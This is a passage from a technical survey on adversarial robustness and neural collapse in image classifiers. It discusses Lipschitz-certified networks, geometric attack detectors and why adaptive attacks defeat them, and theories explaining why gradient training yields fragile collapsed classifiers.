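The advantage under FGSM is hard to interpret because some of it may have existed before the attack. The attacked networks had trained with 40% of their labels wrong, and at that noise level a new linear classifier on the frozen features reached a clean accuracy of 80.52% with the block penalty and 76.20% without it. The method succeeds most clearly at resisting wrong training labels, which is useful but different from resisting an attacker who edits test images. On CIFAR-100 with 90% label noise, the same kind of classifier reached 74.21% with the penalty and 52.74% without it.

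Compactness improved, with the ratio of between-class to within-class scatter rising from 0.77 to 2.44 on CIFAR-100. Like the compactness penalty, the block structure changed the geometry as intended but did not protect the network from a standard iterative attack.

### Limiting input sensitivity

The earlier toy example, which showed that collapse does not determine robustness, had one fragile input and one very stable one. *CÆNL* constructs a network in which every training input is fragile. The small ReLU network separates four inputs in the unit square and has a narrow spike for each one, which starts at the input's horizontal position and reverses the feature a distance $\eta$ to the right. The spikes do not change any measurement at the training inputs, but shifting the inputs right by $\eta$ flips all four predictions. Without the spikes, the boundary is 0.25 from each input.

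The spikes need a slope of about $2/\eta$, so limiting the slope would rule out narrow ones. A loss computed only from clean features does not limit the slope.

A Lipschitz constant is a limit of this kind. A feature map has Lipschitz constant $L$ if no change to the image moves the feature by more than $L$ times the change's length. Consider a fully collapsed ten-class network whose class means have length $r$. A feature at its class mean is $0.745\,r$ from the nearest boundary, so no perturbation shorter than

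$$R = 0.745\,\frac{r}{L}$$

can change the prediction. Here the geometry does contribute to a guarantee, but only together with $L$. The simplex's small advantage over perpendicular centres adds about 5% to the guaranteed radius with ten classes, whereas a tenfold reduction in $L$ enlarges it ten times.

For a deep network, the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on $L$. Eighteen layers with a constant of 1.1 each give 5.6, and eighteen with 1.2 give 27. *Parseval Networks* therefore keeps the constants of the individual layers near 1. After each ordinary training step, it adjusts a layer's weight matrix $W$ by

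$$W \leftarrow (1+\beta)W-\beta\,WW^\top W ,$$

which turns a singular value $s$ into $s+\beta s(1-s^2)$. Values above 1 shrink and values below 1 grow. With $\beta = 0.1$, for example, 1.5 becomes 1.31 and 0.5 becomes 0.54. The method only nudges the weights in this direction, so it doesn't by itself prove a bound for the final network.

Certified Lipschitz networks provide a proof of robustness. Some use layers whose Lipschitz constants cannot exceed 1, and others compute a bound during training. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, showed how to train for the resulting guarantee. If the whole network, from image to scores, has Lipschitz constant $L_f$, and the correct score exceeds every other by more than $\sqrt2\,L_f\,\epsilon$, no perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can change the decision. The certified accuracy is the share of test images that are classified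 correctly and satisfy this condition. It is a lower bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack at that radius, while accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper bound. Checking the certified accuracy doesn't require an adaptive attack, but the bound on $L_f$ has to be valid.

Certified networks have lower clean accuracy, and their guarantees cover a smaller radius. Papers usually report certified results on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255, or 0.14, whereas the usual $\ell_\infty$ attack allows a change with a Euclidean length of 1.74. The product of layer constants can also be far above the network's real sensitivity, as in the earlier two-layer example, and the certificate then fails to cover some safe images.

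A Lipschitz limit also restricts how far apart collapse can place the classes. In ordinary training, the network can lower the cross-entropy loss indefinitely by lengthening its features. With $L$ fixed, two images of different classes at distance $D$ can have features at most $LD$ apart. If both features sit at vertices of the ten-class simplex, then $1.49\,r \le LD$, and the guaranteed radius $R$ can be at most $D/2$. Collapse remains possible, but the network can no longer increase the margin by changing scale. Comparing the certified accuracy of networks trained with simplex centres and with less even centres, using the same lengths and $L$, would be a good test of the simplex itself.

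### Detecting attacked or doubtful inputs

A defence can also use the class geometry to detect attacks rather than resist them, by rejecting inputs whose features lie in unusual places. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) measures the Mahalanobis distance from a feature to the nearest class mean and combines the distances from several layers.

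*CÆNL* includes a related score, the squared deviation of an image's feature from the mean of its predicted class, with each coordinate divided by that class's variance. The method uses the score to select images for labelling, not to detect attacks. Without any penalty on scatter, networks that selected images this way reached a clean accuracy of 70.19%, compared with 69.29% for random selection and 71.46% for selection by the uncertainty of the predicted probabilities. An unusual feature is thus some indication that an image is worth labelling, but the predicted probabilities were a better one. The score can be high even when the prediction is confident, because it measures distance from the class mean and not closeness to a boundary.

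Cluster leaping makes attacked images harder to detect. The group means of attacked features had nearly the right directions but unequal lengths, so a detector that checks only angles would miss many attacked images that checking lengths might catch.

However, an attacker who knows the test can try to pass it. The table shows how far a feature must move from its own class mean before the detector accepts it as a member of another class, in the ten-class simplex with means of length 1.

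| Features that the detector accepts | Shortest move to a wrong class |
|---|---|
| all | 0.75 |
| length within 10% of 1 | 0.78 |
| angle to a class mean below 10° | 1.00 |
| both conditions | 1.30 |
| distance to a class mean below 0.2 | 1.29 |

The feature's length may be the better clue to a careless attack, but checking length alone hardly hinders a careful attacker, who can cross the boundary where the length is normal. Checking the angle alone is better, but it can still be evaded near the origin, where a very short feature can point in any direction. Checking both makes the attacker move the feature 1.7 times as far. At the usual $\ell_\infty$ radius, this raises the average sensitivity needed along the path from 0.43 to about 0.75, though a sufficiently sensitive feature map would still fail.

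These thresholds suit training images. The features of clean test images scatter much more, so a detector using these thresholds would reject many of them. Looser thresholds reduce the false alarms but make it easier for attacks to go undetected.

Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), using attacks that took the detector into account. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022), Tramèr gave a theoretical reason for the difficulty. Suppose a detector and classifier together accept every clean image with its correct label, and for any perturbation up to $\epsilon$ either give the correct label or reject the image. Given an attacked image within $\epsilon/2$ of a clean one, one can search within $\epsilon/2$ of the attacked image for an input that the detector accepts, and use its label.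 The search always succeeds because the clean image is one such input, and any accepted input it finds lies within $\epsilon$ of the clean image, so the label must be correct.

Perfect detection at radius $\epsilon$ thus implies perfectly robust classification at $\epsilon/2$, although the search may take an impractical amount of computation. The argument holds for each image separately, so it also covers imperfect detectors. A geometric detector that worked on 90% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, so a claim to have such a detector needs the same adaptive testing as a claim of robust classification.

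## Theories of why training produces fragile collapsed classifiers

Both robust and fragile feature maps can collapse on the training data, as the two-point example showed, but standard training reliably produces fragile ones. Something in the data or the training procedure must favour fragile maps. The most precise explanations come from two-layer networks trained on artificial data, where researchers can prove which solution training reaches.

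### Why small weights favour fragile networks

The margin results of Ji and colleagues treat features as free vectors, so they cannot describe perturbed inputs. A similar theorem holds for networks that compute their features from inputs. Take a two-layer ReLU network

$$N(x)=\sum_j v_j\max(0,\;w_j^\top x+b_j)$$

and train it by gradient flow on the logistic loss, without weight decay, on examples with labels $y_i=\pm1$. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee zero training error, the direction of the parameters $\theta$ converges to a stationary point of

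$$\min_\theta\;\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_iN(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for all } i .$$

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) showed that these stationary points can be fragile at every training example. Their data consist of $m$ inputs of length $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, nearly perpendicular to one another, so any two lie about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart. For such data, there is a robust network that can be fooled only by a perturbation proportional to $\sqrt d$. But at every stationary point, a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ is enough to fool the network, provided each class has a fixed share of the examples.

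A small example with $d=100$ shows why. The inputs are the hundred coordinate directions, each scaled to length 10, with fifty in each class. Vardi and colleagues compare two networks that give each example its own neuron, one with biases and one without. The table also includes a third network with one neuron per class, whose weight vector is proportional to the sum of that class's inputs. All three output exactly $+1$ or $-1$ on the training examples. The last column gives the quantity that training tends to reduce, minimized by rescaling each neuron's input and output weights.

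| Network | Distance from an example to the boundary | $\tfrac12\Vert\theta\Vert^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per example, with biases | 5 | 102 |
| One neuron per example, no biases | 1.4 | 10 |
| One neuron per class, no biases | 1 | 1.4 |

The biases in the first network keep each neuron switched off except near its own example, so a small perturbation affects only one neuron. But these biases increase the parameter norm without increasing the margin. The third network has the smallest parameter norm because fifty examples share a neuron, but that neuron responds to movement in fifty directions. As a result, each example is a distance of 1 from the boundary, although the nearest example of the other class is 14.1 away.

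The general proof finds one direction that works against every example. At a stationary point, each weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs,

$$w_j=v_j\sum_i \lambda_i\,s_{ij}\,y_i\,x_i ,\qquad \lambda_i\ge0,\; 0\le s_{ij}\le1,$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if neuron $j$ is active on example $i$ and 0 if it is inactive. Now let $u=\sum_i y_ix_i$. The inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the product of $u$ with any nonzero $w_j$ has the same sign as $v_j$. Moving a positive example against $u$ therefore lowers the input to every positive neuron and raises the input to every negative one. Some negative neurons may be inactive at first, so part of the perturbation only brings them to their threshold. The rest pushes the output from 1 down to $-1$. The vector $u$ is about $\sqrt{md}$ long, but a step of order $u/m$ suffices, which gives the length $\sqrt{d/m}$.

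The same perturbation, with its sign flipped for some examples, fools the network on every example, whatever the network's width or starting point. The proof covers only up to roughly $d$ examples, and far fewer when the inputs are less perpendicular. In experiments with up to $d^{1.5}$ random examples, one small perturbation still fooled the network on all the examples at the margin, which made up at least 92% of the training set.

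*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new inputs and larger training sets. The inputs come from $k$ Gaussian clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length $\sqrt d$, and each cluster has one of two labels. With high probability, every stationary point classifies almost all new inputs correctly, yet a single vector of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ changes almost all of those classifications. Another network of the same kind withstands perturbations up to $\sqrt d/8$. The preference for small weights thus explains both the good test accuracy and the fragility.

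### Averaging produces collapse as well as fragility

Neither theorem shows that the fragile networks have collapsed. A result in *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) fills this gap for a simple case. Its data are again Gaussian clusters, now with exactly perpendicular centres $\mu_j$. Li and colleagues fix the last layer and train the first by gradient descent from small random weights. They prove that the weight vector of every positive neuron approaches the same multiple of the sum of the positive cluster centres, and likewise for the negative neurons. ("Feature" in their title means a cluster centre in input space.)

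This theorem implies collapse. An input from any positive cluster activates all the positive neurons about equally and leaves the negative ones almost inactive, so the hidden-layer features no longer show which cluster the input came from. Within each class, the scatter of the features around the class mean vanishes relative to the size of that mean as $d$ grows. The two class means are opposite after subtracting their average, so they form the two-class simplex, and the last-layer weights align with them. The theorem also implies that the network has almost no robust accuracy against perturbations of radius on the order of $\sqrt{d/k}$.

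Because the solution is so simple, we can follow an attack on it. Rescale the cluster centres to length 1, ignore the noise, and take a hundred clusters, fifty per class. Write the feature as two numbers, the responses of the positive and negative neurons, scaled so that clean inputs give $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. A perturbation of length $t$ along the shared direction moves a positive input's feature to

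$$\big(\max(0,\,1-5t),\;5t\big).$$

The feature reaches the boundary at $t=0.1$ and the other class mean at $t=0.2$. The cluster centres are 1.41 apart, so the best possible classifier would withstand perturbations of up to about 0.71.

The model reproduces both cluster leaping and the stability under Gaussian noise. In 3,072 dimensions, random noise of length 0.2 typically moves an input only 0.004 along the shared direction. If the classes contain different numbers of clusters, the perturbed features have unequal lengths. With sixty positive and forty negative clusters, a perturbation of length 0.25 moves a positive input's feature exactly to the negative class mean, but moves a negative input's feature 1.5 times as far from the origin as the positive mean.

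The model only partly matches real networks. In the model, the same perturbation works on every input in a class, so attacked features stay as tightly clustered as clean ones, whereas Su and colleagues found much more scatter in real networks. The theorem also covers only two classes and one hidden layer, and requires $d$ to grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$.

Li and colleagues then trained on the same inputs with one label per cluster. Each neuron now aligns with a single cluster centre, and the resulting two-class decision withstands perturbations of size proportional to $\sqrt d$. This network also collapses, to $k$ perpendicular points that form a simplex once their average is subtracted. Gradient descent on the same inputs can therefore produce a fragile collapsed network or a robust one, depending on how detailed the labels are.

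Li and colleagues found a similar effect of labels on CIFAR-10, after merging its ten classes into two groups of five. A ResNet18 trained on all ten labels was more robust at telling the groups apart than one trained on the two group labels. But ten labels are not enough to make a network robust, since ordinary ten-class networks have no accuracy under PGD at 8/255. If averaging explains this remaining fragility, each class must contain many distinct patterns, such as different poses or backgrounds, that the network merges. Detailed labels don't guarantee robustness either, because Li and colleagues also construct a network that fits the cluster labels almost perfectly and is still fragile.

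*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) studies how collapse arises in two-layer networks that start from small weights. It assumes orthogonally separable data, in which two inputs have a positive inner product exactly when they belong to the same class. The clusters in the fragility proofs do not meet this condition, because two clusters of the same class can be perpendicular. The two sets of theorems therefore cannot be combined directly, even though they concern nearly the same networks and training.

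### A different activation changes the solution

If averaging causes the fragility, discouraging it should help. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, do this by changing the activation function. For an input of length 1, their version multiplies a neuron's ReLU output by

$$\cos(x,w_j)^{\,p-1},$$

so a neuron responds weakly unless its weight vector points almost directly at the input. With $p=1$ this is the ordinary ReLU. The average of fifty perpendicular cluster centres has a cosine of 0.14 with each of them. At $p=3$, a neuron aligned with that average therefore keeps only 2% of its response, while a neuron aligned with one centre keeps its full response to that cluster.

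Min and Vidal prove that for $K$ clusters with little noise, the averaging classifier fails at a radius of $1/\sqrt K$, and the classifier with specialised neurons at $\sqrt2/2$. For a hundred clusters, these radii are 0.1 and 0.71. They conjecture that training finds these two classifiers. In support, they prove that ReLU neurons near the average direction stay there early in training, whereas neurons with $p\ge3$ drift away from it. In their experiments with ten clusters, the trained networks came close to the predicted classifiers. Li and colleagues later proved the ReLU half of the conjecture in a slightly different setting.

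When trained to tell even from odd MNIST digits, networks with larger $p$ were more robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks and slightly more accurate on clean images. Their neurons did not learn individual digits, but their hidden features spread over more dimensions. Min and Vidal say these features "collapse less" and conjecture that this explains the robustness.

The cluster model gives a reason to doubt that explanation. With one specialised neuron for each of a hundred clusters, the features of each class sit at fifty separate points, and the total scatter within classes is 98 times the scatter between them. Adding a layer that sums the neurons of each class leaves every decision unchanged, so the network is just as robust, but its last-layer features are now completely collapsed. The robustness comes from neurons that each respond to one cluster, whichever layer they are in.

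This example also shows that the usual NC1 trace can miss scatter. The trace is already zero before the extra layer, because all the scatter is perpendicular to the line between the two class means. A comparison of activation functions should therefore report the total scatter as well.

### Predictive patterns that people do not see

In the proofs, the fragility comes from the preference for small weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) emphasises the data instead. It argues that natural images contain "non-robust features", which are patterns in the image (not last-layer features) that predict the class well but that a small perturbation can reverse. Training only for accuracy does not penalise a network for using them.

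In their main test, they perturb an image slightly until a trained network assigns it to another class, then label it as that class. To a person, the result looks like a mislabelled picture, such as a dog marked as a cat. They then train a new network on these images alone and test it on ordinary images with correct labels. The new network performs far better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that indicate the target class in ordinary images too. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of the finding, points out that it also explains why an attack on one network often fools another, because both have learned the same patterns.

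The cluster model contains such a pattern. With fifty clusters per class, every clean input has a coordinate of $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ along the shared direction, and its sign gives the label. Frei and colleagues prove that the sign also matches the label with high probability in their data. Suppose we give every input a random new label and, if the label changed, shift the input by 0.2 along the shared direction so that the sign matches the new label. The label can now be predicted only from this small coordinate, not from the input's original cluster. A network that learns to use the coordinate will classify clean inputs correctly. In this model, the small-weights and non-robust-pattern explanations are the same, because training averages the clusters, and the average is a predictive pattern that is easy to reverse.

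Ilyas and colleagues did not study collapsed networks, but their account would explain why attacked features end up near another vertex. In the terminal phase, training moves the features of every image with class B's patterns towards B's vertex. If an attack adds some of those patterns, the network responds to them as it does in real images of B. Random noise contains very little of any one pattern, so it should have little effect. The original class's patterns are still in the image, and they could pull the feature partly back and cause the extra scatter that the averaging model lacks. If some classes have stronger non-robust patterns than others, the lengths would be unequal, but the account does not predict which classes these are or how large the differences should be.

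One could test this by attacking one collapsed network and feeding the perturbed images to another trained from a different initialization. If the perturbations contain real patterns of the target class, the second network's features should also move towards its own vertex for that class. If the perturbations depend on quirks of the first network, the second network's features should move little or in unrelated directions.

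### Attacked inputs in flat regions

A third line of work concerns the flatness of the loss, which measures how little the loss changes when the network's weights change slightly. Flat solutions often generalise well, and several researchers had suggested that they are also robust. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *The Uncanny Valley*, measured flatness at each step of an attack. For an example with feature $h$, last-layer weights $W$ and predicted probabilities $p_c$, their sharpness measure is

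$$\kappa=\|W\|^2\,\|h\|^2\sum_c p_c(1-p_c).$$

The sum is small when the network is confident, whether or not it is right.

Walter and colleagues trained four kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and attacked test images with ten-step PGD at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose for about three steps and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept growing until it levelled off. Attacked images end up in flat regions where the network is confidently wrong, which the researchers call uncanny valleys. Adversarial training delayed the fall in sharpness. Under a 20-step attack at 12/255, attacked images stayed in sharp regions if the network had been trained at a radius above 5/255.

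Cluster leaping would produce this rise and fall. An example is a collapsed ten-class network with vertices of length 1, where each class's score is ten times the feature's inner product with that class's vertex. Without the constant factor $\|W\|^2$, the sharpness is 0.0003 at one vertex, rises to 0.23 halfway to a second vertex, and returns to 0.0003 at the second vertex. At the point opposite the first vertex, where the nine wrong classes tie, it is 0.89.

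The angles Su and colleagues measured do not show whether individual features leap in an untargeted attack or stop at a boundary or an opposite point. Sharpness would stay high at either stopping place, but it falls almost to zero, which suggests that most attacked features travel well past the boundary. This evidence is indirect, because Walter and colleagues did not measure collapse. Sharpness also cannot show how far past the boundary a feature stops. A feature twice as long as the vertex gives an even lower value, so flatness is compatible with unequal lengths but does not predict them.

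Flatness at the training examples also doesn't explain why training selects fragile networks. The formula for flatness uses only the feature, the weights and the probabilities at each training example. In the two-point example, these are the same wherever the switch is, so the robust map and the most fragile one are equally flat.

In a later paper, *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Walter and colleagues conclude that flatness gives local but not global robustness. If the feature map has Lipschitz constant $L$ and the feature has length at least $r$, a perturbation of length $\delta$ changes the feature by at most a fraction $L\delta/r$ of its length. Because the last layer is linear, this has the same effect on the scores as changing the weights by the same relative amount. Flatness limits how much such a change can raise the loss, at least close to the example.

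The ratio $L/r$ also determines the guaranteed radius of a collapsed network with a Lipschitz limit, so flatness does not remove the need to control input sensitivity. Because $L$ describes the worst direction, the bound is the same for random noise and an attack of the same length, so it cannot explain why noise does much less damage.

Research on flatness and collapse has concentrated on generalisation. Han, Adilova and Petzka (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, prove that collapse leads to this kind of flatness under standard assumptions. In their experiments, networks encouraged to collapse generalised as well as networks prevented from collapsing, while networks pushed away from flat solutions generalised only after a delay. They did not test these networks against adversarial attacks. Together with the later result of Walter and colleagues, the theorem implies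 that a collapsed network has some protected region around each training example, but the size of that region still depends on $L/r$.
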